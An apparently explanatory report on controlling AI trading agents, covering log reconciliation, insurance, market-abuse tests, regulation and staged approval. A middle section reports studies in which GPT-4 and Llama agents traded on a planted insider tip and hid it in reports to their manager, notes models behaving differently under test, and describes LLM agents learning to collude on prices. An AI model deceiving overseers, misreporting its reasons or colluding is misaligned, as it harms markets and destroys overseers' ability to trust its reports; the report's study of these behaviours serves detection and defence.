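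Suppose the agent's log for one day shows three purchases totalling $28.50, while the wallet shows four totalling $38. One request timed out, so the agent recorded a failure and tried again, but the vendor charged for both. The amounts are within every cap, so only comparing the log with the wallet reveals the extra $9.50. Since this was a purchase, the owner can ask the vendor for a refund.

The right response to a mismatch between the statement and the logs depends on what differs. If a payment appears on the statement but in neither log, someone may have stolen a credential, so the owner should revoke the mandate first and investigate afterwards. If a payment appears in the logs but not on the statement, it may still be pending, and its amount should stay reserved. If only the amount differs, the cause is often a fee or a currency conversion. For trades, the program should compare quantities,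 prices and fees as well as cash.

Each log entry should identify the mandate, the model version, the data the agent used and the person or rule that approved the payment. Each AP2 receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate, so a program can match the two. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the logs, and it shouldn't be able to read stored credentials. MetaMask, which makes crypto wallets, keeps session data for its agent wallet in a file with restricted permissions on the owner's computer, but such permissions usually don't stop an agent running under the owner's login from reading the file.

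### Who pays when the limits fail

In most cases the owner pays. Like Robinhood, Coinbase leaves the risk of an agent's transactions with its customers.

A few products offer some protection. MetaMask, for example, guarantees transactions through its agent wallet against loss up to $10,000, if they are "deemed safe" and meet its terms. An owner should check whether the guarantee covers an agent's mistakes, because a payment can pass a security check and still go to the wrong person.

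*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader arrangement, the Agentic Risk Standard. It separates the fee for the agent's service from the principal, here the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. Escrow can't protect the principal, because a trading agent needs that money before anyone can judge the result. An underwriter therefore charges a premium and promises to repay defined losses up to a limit. The underwriter can also demand collateral, a deposit that the agent's provider loses if the agent fails.

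In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The service fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents, and the provider deposits $1 as collateral. If a failure lost the whole $10, the underwriter would repay Andy and recover $1 from the deposit, for a net loss of $9. Ignoring the underwriter's own costs, the premium covers the expected loss if the chance of such a failure is at most 0.20 / 9, or about 2.2%.

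The proposal also separates approval from custody. When an assistant acts for Andy, both the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the release of the $10. The money can therefore move while Andy is asleep if the underwriter approves, but the underwriter has a reason to check its own risk and no particular reason to check whether Andy still wants the exchange. If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange can go ahead only after Andy signs to accept the full risk.

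Hua and colleagues tested the arrangement in a simulation and left the pricing of each risk to the underwriter. The price could be prohibitive for an agent that trades often. Suppose the agent places 20 orders a day from the $100,000 account and, as before, a mistaken $5,000 order costs $250 to reverse. If 1% of orders are mistaken, fair premiums come to $2.50 an order, or $12,500 over 250 trading days. If 0.1% are mistaken, the total is $1,250.

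An underwriter would want more evidence for the lower error rate than the agent's stated confidence. If the agent places 3,000 independent orders without a mistake, the underwriter can be about 95% sure that its true error rate is below 0.1%. At 20 orders a day, that takes 150 trading days, and the count starts again when the model changes.

A policy also has to define which losses it covers. If it covered every trading loss, the owner could let the agent make reckless bets, keep the gains and pass the losses to the underwriter. It makes more sense to insure errors that can be proved from the records, such as a duplicate order or a payment outside the mandate. The owner would still bear the loss from a correctly executed trade based on a bad forecast.

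## Checking for market abuse and agents acting alike

An agent can forecast well, stay within every limit and still do harm in two ways. It may break the law to make money, which better forecasts don't prevent. It may also trade the same way as thousands of other agents, so a loss that looked small in its own tests grows when they all sell at once.

### A tip about a merger

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on illegal trading by a language model. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a fictional firm. The model's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and the model's search for ordinary trades failed. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger and reminded it that management wouldn't approve of insider trading.

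GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of runs. In about 90% of those runs, it hid the tip in its report to the manager and gave another reason for the trade. Nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie. Instructions against illegal conduct made the trade less common but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers designed this one scenario to put the model under pressure, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary trading. The false reports matter more to a deployer, because they show that a deployer can't clear a suspicious trade on the agent's own explanation.

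*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reused the scenario with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, which also concealed insider trading. The researchers trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity. Across their tests, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when they set it to flag 1% of ordinary chat. A deployer can't use such a detector on a closed model, and the researchers didn't consider it reliable enough to be a defence by itself.

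A deployer can run a version of the experiment on any agent by planting a tip in its simulated inbox, then checking its orders and its explanation. If the agent ignores the tip in all 300 independent runs, the deployer can be about 95% sure that it would use such a tip less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so the deployer also has to monitor live trades.

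### Tests for spoofing, wash trades and inside information

Spoofing means placing orders and intending to cancel them before they fill, to create a false impression of demand. In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, so the reported volume rises but ownership doesn't change. A firm can search its agent's order log for both, and for signs of trading on inside information.

| Conduct | Pattern in the log | Comparison to make | Control in the order path |
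|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Large orders on one side, cancelled seconds after a small order fills on the other | How often the agent cancels similar orders at other times | A cap on open orders opposite the one it wants filled |
| Wash trade | A matching purchase and sale by accounts with the same owner | Whether the owner's total holding changed | Refusal of any order that could match another of the owner's orders |
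| Inside information | Well-timed trades shortly before announcements | How often the agent is right at other times | A list of companies the agent may not trade |

Suppose an agent normally cancels 30% of its large buy orders within five seconds. When it had just sold a small amount, it cancelled 40 out of 50 such orders that quickly. The expected number is 15, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the agent may have cancelled because the same news that led it to sell also made buying unattractive. A reviewer can check whether the large orders appeared only when the agent had something to sell, and whether it then sold at better prices.

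Wash trades can happen by accident if one owner runs several agents. One agent might sell a share because its forecast has worsened while another buys it. Neither agent's log looks suspicious alone, so the check has to cover all the owner's accounts. On a crypto market, the owner needs a complete list of its wallets.

Suppose a firm checking for the use of inside information finds that an agent got the direction right in 16 of 20 trades made in the two days before company announcements. If half would normally be right, the chance of 16 or more is about 0.6%. That justifies an investigation, though a firm that checks hundreds of agents should expect a few such results by luck. The investigator can then look up the source and publication time of everything the agent read before each trade. An agent connected to its owner's work email might have read about the employer's results before publication,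 so the safest choice is not to connect it.

### How trading programs can learn to collude

Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, but programs can reach a similar result without an agreement.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which an asset gets a new true value each round. A few informed traders learn this value and decide how much to buy or sell, while other investors trade at random or respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders, without knowing who sent them. Informed buying pushes the price up towards the true value, so each informed trader earns less when the others trade more.

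The informed traders are programs that use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program estimates the long-run profit from every order size in every situation, which includes the previous round's price. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and then updates:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next round)

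Here *a* sets how quickly the program learns, and *d* sets how heavily it weights future profits. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

A simplified example with two traders shows why holding back is profitable. Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its starting price, and every 100 shares the traders buy raise the price by $1.

| Orders | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
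|---|---|---|
| Both compete, buying 400 shares each | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back, buying 300 each | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| The first buys 450, the second 300 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

If both traders are holding back, either can gain $225 by buying 450 shares instead. But if the other responds by competing, the first trader makes $200 less in each round of competition than it would if both held back. Two such rounds cost it more than the $225 it gained, provided it values future profits almost as much as current ones.

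Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that programs can learn this kind of retaliation from prices alone. In the example, the price rises by $6 when both hold back and by $7.50 when only one does. If random trading usually moves the price by 50 cents, the extra $1.50 stands out and can trigger retaliation. If it moves the price by $5, the programs can't tell a rival's large order from noise.

They also found collusive profits in noisy markets, where this mechanism fails. Bad luck costs more on a large order. For example, an unexpected $5 rise in the price costs a buyer of 450 shares $2,250 and a buyer of 300 shares $1,500. After some bad luck, a program may underrate large orders and stop choosing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If it overrates a small order, it keeps choosing that order, and the results soon correct the estimate. Programs with the same learning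 method share this bias, so they all trade too little, and each profits because the others do. In both cases, prices also reflect less of what the informed traders know.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The simulated market has a fixed number of informed traders, but a real one may attract more. If a third trader entered the example while the first two still bought 300 shares each, its best order would also be 300 shares. The price would then rise by $9, and each trader would earn only $900. Collusion is therefore more plausible where few traders have the information or technology to compete.

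Slow learning is another problem, because the programs need millions of rounds. At one round a second, a US trading day has 23,400 rounds, so ten million would take 427 trading days, and the market would change in the meantime. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) raise similar doubts in *Artificial Collusion* about Q-learning programs that set shop prices. A firm could train its program much faster in a simulator, but the program would then have to stay restrained when trading against rivals that learned differently.

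Language models may not need that long, because their training text already covers pricing and retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above that level the prices went. The agents were selling products, not trading assets, so the study answers the objection about speed but doesn't show that trading agents would do the same.

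A firm can test its agent against copies of itself in a simulator. The tester makes one copy trade 50% more for a round, then checks whether the others place larger orders for a while and then return to smaller ones, which would suggest learned retaliation. The bias against large orders produces no retaliation, so the tester also has to calculate each agent's most profitable order given the others' trades, and check whether the agents consistently trade less than that.

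### 1,544 accounts and one token

Agents can act alike without colluding. In the first DX fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour, with purchases peaking at 441 a minute. Barton and colleagues also found that portfolios became more alike over the 21 days. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number that either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

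Some of that rise may have come from the competition's rules, which periodically removed the weakest token. Two agents that each pick four tokens at random from 12 have an average overlap of 0.22, which rises to 0.36 when only eight tokens are left. The study's 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, also need to be compared with a baseline. The fleet averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes, so ten sales in that time would be routine across the whole market but unusual in a single token.

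All the accounts in this fleet ran the same model, with the same kind of prompt and market data, so the record can't show how much of the herding came from the model. Barton and colleagues isolated one cause in their second fleet, whose agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. The agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list but had almost the same market conditions. Agents with different strategies can therefore crowd into the same trade because they see the same list.

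The herding wasn't entirely one-way, since 92.9% of the first fleet's trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling. The tokens were also small. Robinhood's agentic accounts held over $250 million in October, which is little compared with trading in the largest US shares but more than 12 times the volume of a share that trades $20 million a day. A crowd of agents could therefore overwhelm a smaller company's shares well before it threatened the whole market.

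A trading cost that is negligible for one agent can be large when many agents place the same trade. Under the square-root formula described earlier, an order for 0.01% of a share's daily volume costs about 0.02% if the share's daily volatility is 2%. If 1,000 agents send that order at the same time, they trade 10% of the daily volume and the cost rises to about 0.63%, over 30 times the estimate from testing each agent alone.

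### Ten agents that make the same mistake

An owner might try to reduce risk by dividing money among several agents, but this works only if their errors differ. Suppose each agent's result typically misses its forecast by $1,000, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The typical error of n agents together is:

$1,000 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the number of independent agents that would provide the same diversification.

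| Correlation | Typical combined error of 10 agents | Independent agents that 10 are worth | Independent agents that 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,162 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | $4,359 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | $7,416 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | $10,000 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between agents is 0.5, a hundred agents are barely better than ten, and however many there are, they are never better than two independent agents.

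Calibration doesn't reveal whether agents make the same errors at the same time. Suppose ten agents each state a 10% chance of error and are wrong on 10% of trades, and the owner trades only when a majority agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong together is about one in 6,800. If all the errors come from a shared news feed, the chance is one in ten, but each agent's calibration record is the same in both cases.

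The owner can estimate the correlation by comparing the agents' errors on the same days, separately for calm and volatile markets. Using different models may lower the correlation, but only if the agents also have different data and prompts. Adding a random delay to each agent's schedule keeps them from all sending orders on the hour, but it won't help for long if they all still decide to sell. The owner can't use any of this to predict what other people's agents will do, so the crash tests described earlier should include many other traders selling the same positions.

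### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England was worried about AI trading programs acting alike before retail agents existed. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall discussed how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole financial system. He warned that AI trading programs could make markets more correlated, or learn that they can profit by amplifying a shock (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE speech monsters in the deep*, 2024). In October 2025, he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

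In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that financial firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, cited this judgement in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) while rejecting the Treasury Select Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Treasury Select Committee had called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden replied that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests.

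By her June speech, Breeden was asking whether firms could use agents properly and also whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain what agents do. She warned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility. The Bank is studying this with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, in a simulated market where language-model agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the work as ongoing in June.

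The Bank and the FCA published a survey of financial firms in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, of the firms that answered in full, 46% had agents acting within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered in full, so 2% is about two firms. The survey covers agents used for any purpose, and it counts firms rather than money, although one large trading firm could matter more than dozens of small ones.

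On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning other traders' willingness to buy and sell. Hall's position had changed little since 2024, except that he was now talking about agents.

The FPC's latest assessment came two weeks later in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which states that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter, but it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also noted that agents could drain deposits or move markets faster even if each one worked as intended. A firm can't rule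 out these effects by testing only its own agent.

### Who could stop every agent at once?

In her June speech, Breeden suggested studying whether markets need a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She didn't say who would operate it.

US exchanges already pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless the close is near. If it reaches 20%, they end trading for the day. A rule like this is quick and doesn't require anyone to judge what caused the fall. A regulator could consider the cause, but might take longer to decide than the crash lasts. An AI company could stop many agents at once by cutting off its model, but it wouldn't know what positions they held or which were about to close a risky trade.

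A switch that stops only AI agents also needs a way to identify their orders. EU rules already require trading firms to label orders that come from algorithms, but the label also covers fixed-rule programs with no AI model. A broker like Robinhood could label orders from its agentic accounts. Orders would be hard to label if a person copied an agent's advice by hand, or if an agent traded through an anonymous crypto wallet. Traders would also have a reason to avoid the label if labelled orders might be frozen in a crash.

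Banks have a related problem with customers' agents. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, is concerned that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer authorised an agent. The FPC says firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority, according to Business Quarter. The FCA plans to work on agent identity with industry and AI companies, Legal 500 reports. Until there is a system for identifying agents, a halt that applies to everyone is more practical than one aimed at AI.

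Any halt can prevent traders from closing positions. Suppose the $100,000 account described earlier holds its maximum of $150,000 in shares when a switch freezes only AI agents. If other traders continue and prices fall another 10%, the account loses $15,000, five times its daily loss limit, before its agent can sell. A halt on one exchange can also leave a trader unable to close a position there while its hedge keeps trading on another. And if agents had placed half of the buy orders in the market, freezing the agents would remove those orders just when sellers needed them.

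Allowing agents only to close positions is a sensible rule for a single account, but it could make a crash worse if it applied to every account. In the four days to 15 August, about 78% of the new positions in the second DX fleet were bets on rising prices. Agents close such positions by selling, so in a market full of similar agents, the rule would leave many sellers and few agents allowed to buy from them.

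Traders may also rush to sell if they expect a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule ended trading early on its first day and again three days later, when the market had been open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed the rule for encouraging people to sell before trading stopped. Agents could do this faster, especially if many of them ran on the same model and had read about the same threshold.

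An agent's owner can prepare for a halt without knowing who would order it. The crash replays should include an hour, and then a full day, in which the agent can't trade while prices keep falling. If the account wouldn't survive, the owner has to reduce its leverage in advance, because a stop-loss order can't fill while the market is closed.

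## Assigning responsibility and approving the system

When an agent makes a bad trade, its owner usually bears the loss. Regulators may also pursue the broker, the firm that deployed the agent, a manager at that firm or the company that built it. Whoever will answer for the agent should also decide whether it may trade, so before it trades, the deployer should find out who could be held responsible.

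### Customers, brokers and developers

If a retail customer's agent buys the wrong share, Robinhood's terms treat that decision as the customer's own. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read the customer's promise to assume all risk as covering even regulatory or criminal violations by the agent. But a contract only divides losses between the customer and the broker, and doesn't stop a regulator from pursuing either of them. Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act also voids any term that waives compliance with the Act.

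The broker's duties depend on its role in the trade. Under Regulation Best Interest, a US broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If the customer's outside agent picked the share, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. That argument is weaker when the broker hosts the agent in its own app. The Market Access Rule applies in both cases, but it mainly protects the broker.

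The developer's position is less clear. Under US law, anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay is an investment adviser with duties to clients. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this definition doesn't cover publishers of impersonal newsletters. An agent that reads one customer's holdings and picks trades for that account doesn't look much like a newsletter, so a developer who charges for it may be an adviser. The company that supplies the underlying model fits the definition less well, since it sells text on any subject. The Husch Blackwell lawyers think the SEC may settle these questions one enforcement case at a time, over years of litigation.

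A firm that deploys an agent has less room to dispute its responsibility. According to the same lawyers, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reported that four leading UK regulators had taken the same view of organisations that deploy agents.

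It is harder to hold anyone responsible for offences that require intent. Spoofing under US futures law, for example, requires an intent to cancel the order. If an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, perhaps no person had that intent. The CFTC's broader fraud rule also covers recklessness, which is easier to prove. A firm that found a suspicious pattern in its agent's log and let the agent keep trading would struggle to deny that it was reckless. A firm that runs the conduct tests described earlier therefore has to act on the results.

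The UK also holds individual managers responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank or investment firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has also required firms to certify the fitness of staff who approve trading algorithms or decide whether those algorithms remain compliant. A manager who approved an agent would therefore want a record of the test results available at the time.

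A US bank may find it harder to say who that manager is. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests checking whether a bank could name the person, not a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call.

### No rule requires calibrated confidence

None of the main US, UK or EU rules requires an agent's stated confidence to match how often it is right. The closest requirement is the Basel backtest, which tests a bank's value-at-risk estimates but not an agent's confidence in a trade.

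Rule 3110 of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, including written procedures and designated supervisors. When something material goes wrong, the firm must also determine its cause and extent and any harm to customers, according to the National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*.

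Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. FINRA expects firms to adapt their written procedures to the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. A firm could address every risk on that list and still run an agent whose confidence estimates are unreliable, such as one that is wrong half the time it states 90% confidence.

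For 15 years, the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7 set out how US banks should manage the risk of relying on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and considering recalibration when they diverge, which is essentially the testing that an agent's probabilities need.

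But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models, so it may apply to the volatility model that sets an agent's position caps but not to the language model that supplies the probability. It is also unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

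The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with a framework that covers "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework advises examiners to judge a system by what it can do, so a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. It has four illustrative risk tiers and seven factors, including reversibility, autonomy and financial impact, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

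Banks may monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). That would help catch an agent whose ranges are accurate except in a crisis. But the framework creates no requirements for banks.

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. If a firm used the same agent to trade shares and assess loan applicants, the system would be high-risk because of the loan assessments. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and requires that level to be stated, but it does not mention calibration.

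### Questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about trading agents (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches, and whether using an outside agent relieves a broker of any duties. They also asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needs to act. One question listed possible guardrails, including funding limits, position limits, approval procedures and transaction logs. None asked whether an agent's confidence is accurate, although one asked about agents that act on invented or outdated information.

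The lawmakers urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. They asked for answers by 31 July. The SEC doesn't appear to have published a reply.

Atkins had given a partial answer in February, before Robinhood's launch, when he said in the Senate that people were still experimenting and it was probably too early to tell whether brokers had adequate guardrails for agents, according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. He also favoured letting firms try new products for a limited time under relaxed rules. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, seemed more open to new rules. *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reported in May that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees.

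Clear responsibility and approval matter more for some products than for others. On Public, a US broker, customers must approve an agent before it goes live, and SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can backtest, according to WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe*. An outside agent on Robinhood may follow a strategy that neither the broker nor the customer has tested.

### Are the existing rules enough?

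IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, argued in October for technology-neutral rules. He said a firm's obligations don't change because it uses AI. A ban on manipulation, for example, applies whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the order. Likewise, the rule under which Knight Capital paid its penalty doesn't mention AI.

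Rules about a particular technology can also go out of date quickly, whereas supervisors can apply general duties immediately. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June, US bank regulators were relying on existing frameworks to question banks about AI. By October, they were asking what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can audit agents' decisions and how banks would shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

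The case for new rules is that a neutral duty works only if it binds someone who can check the agent. When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker disclaims any supervision of it, the developer may be unregistered, and the customer has no compliance staff. All three can follow the existing rules without anyone testing the agent. Those rules may also fit badly inside firms, since FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

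Neutral rules are probably adequate for most firms, which already have supervisors, records and capital at stake. They lack agreement on how much evidence is enough, and guidance can supply that. The retail gap is more serious. The most practical new rule would require brokers to offer limits on positions, orders and losses that an outside agent can't change. A rule requiring calibrated agents would be much harder to enforce, because testing calibration takes hundreds of forecasts and has to be repeated for each new model.

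### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The deployer starts with one claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims, and keeps dividing those until test results can support each one.

Suppose an owner wants an agent to trade up to $20,000 in the 100 large US shares and five index funds on the permitted list described earlier. The agent can't borrow, sell short, trade options or withdraw money. It may invest at most 60% of the account, with no more than 10% in any one share. The top claim is that the owner will lose no more than $5,000 in this use.

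The order path supports this claim by selling everything when the account falls 10% below the money deposited, a loss of $2,000. Stopping purchases wouldn't be enough, since the agent's shares could keep falling while the owner slept. When the sale is triggered, up to $10,800 is still in shares, and their price could drop before they are sold. On its worst day, 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell 20.5%. If the agent's shares fell 1.3 times as much, about 27%, the account would lose another $2,900, for a total of $4,900. A larger fall would take the loss past the bound, and so could a market that stayed closed for days.

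None of this arithmetic uses the agent's confidence, because the $5,000 bound has to hold even if every estimate is wrong. The owner still needs accurate estimates because they affect how fast the agent uses up its $2,000.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates: losses exceed the agent's 95% VaR on about 5% of days, and fewer than 1% of orders are wrong | 120 days of paper trading with 360 orders | The period may not include a crash | Too many exceptions, or a change of model |
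| Limits: no order outside the stated use reaches the market | 200 deliberately bad orders, all refused | Faults that nobody thought to test | One bad order gets through, or the agent can reach the broker directly |
| Escalation: the owner catches most bad orders, and silence never adds risk | 20 planted errors, and requests left unanswered on purpose | The owner may be more alert during a test | The owner misses most planted errors, or an unanswered purchase goes ahead |
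| Conduct: the agent doesn't manipulate prices or use inside information | 300 simulated runs with a planted tip, and searches of the order log | The model may behave differently in a test | One trade on a tip, or a pattern of cancelled orders with no innocent explanation |
| Monitoring: the owner learns of a fault quickly and can stop the agent | Drills that cut off the data feed, the model and the agent's server | Some faults look like normal trading | A mismatch in the records goes unnoticed for a day |

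A long list of successful tests can make a weak safety case look strong. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem by separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for trusting that conclusion. The second argument attaches to particular points in the first, where the writer has to list any gaps in knowledge, called assurance deficits.

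For example, if the order path refused 200 bad orders in a test, that supports the claim that the limits work. The owner still has to check whether those orders resemble the mistakes the agent makes, whether the test used the same settings as the live account, and whether a limit that stops single orders also stops combinations of them. If the test ran on a copy of the software with an older limits file, the results are valid for that copy but provide little evidence about the live account.

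Adding up the doubts about the individual claims gives only a rough estimate of the chance that they are all true. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is between 75% and 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. The 5% figures would also be guesses. It is safer to make the loss bound depend on as few claims as possible, and here it depends mainly on the limits.

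ISO and IEC, which set international technical standards, have been developing ISO/IEC TS 25223, a specification for uncertainty quantification in AI systems. A specification like this can standardise how developers measure and report uncertainty, but the system's owner still has to decide how much error is tolerable when $20,000 is at stake.

### Approving a $20,000 account

The owner writes down the thresholds before paper trading starts. The agent passes the loss forecast test if its losses exceed the forecast on ten or fewer of 120 days, when six would be normal. If the days are independent, an agent with accurate forecasts passes 96% of the time. An agent whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as stated still passes 34% of the time, which is one reason to start with little money.

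The agent also has to place 360 orders without a wrong share, a wrong quantity or a breach of its instructions. With no errors in 360 independent orders, the owner can be about 95% sure that the true error rate is below 0.83%. The order path has to refuse all 200 bad orders, and the owner has to catch at least 16 of the 20 planted errors. The agent must not trade on the planted tip in any of the 300 runs.

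Suppose the agent has seven exceptions and no wrong orders, ignores every tip, and the owner catches 17 planted errors. But the order path accepts one of the 200 bad orders, a duplicate sent after a timeout. The owner fixes the duplicate check and repeats all 200 tests, because the repair could have broken another control. The order path now blocks all 200 bad orders.

The owner then signs an approval that lists the model version, the stated use, the limits, the accepted loss and an expiry date one year away. In a firm, the developer shouldn't sign it. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change. An individual owner could at least ask someone else to look for flaws in the case.

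| Stage | Total deposited | Loss that stops trading | Accepted loss | Needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trading | $0 | None | None | 120 days, and all the thresholds above |
| 1 | $2,000 | $200 | $500 | 60 days in which every fill, fee and holding matches, and a successful stop with orders open |
| 2 | $5,000 | $500 | $1,250 | 60 more days without a wrong order, and a second set of planted errors |
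| 3 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | 120 more days, with ten or fewer exceptions |
| 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | A new approval each year |

Each loss limit covers all losses since the first deposit. If it reset at every stage, or after every restart, the agent could lose $2,000 several times over.

Profit isn't a condition for any stage, because a profit over 60 days is weak evidence of skill. The loss limit is there because the owner can't afford to lose more, and reaching it doesn't prove that the agent is bad. If the agent keeps 60% of the account in shares with 1% daily volatility and an average return of zero, it has more than a one in four chance of hitting the 10% limit within a year through bad luck.

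In December, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks, asked how examiners could distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. For a pilot like this, one way would be to check whether the firm recorded its thresholds and a fixed maximum loss for each stage before the first trade.

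### Reducing and withdrawing authority

The order path should reduce the agent's authority automatically, but only a person should be able to restore or increase it. To move the agent back a stage, the order path just lowers the amount the agent may invest, so no money has to be withdrawn.

| Event | Immediate effect | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| The account falls 5% below deposits | New positions are half size, and the owner adds no money | A review by the owner |
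| The account falls 10% below deposits | The order path sells everything, and the agent returns to paper trading | A new approval with a new loss limit |
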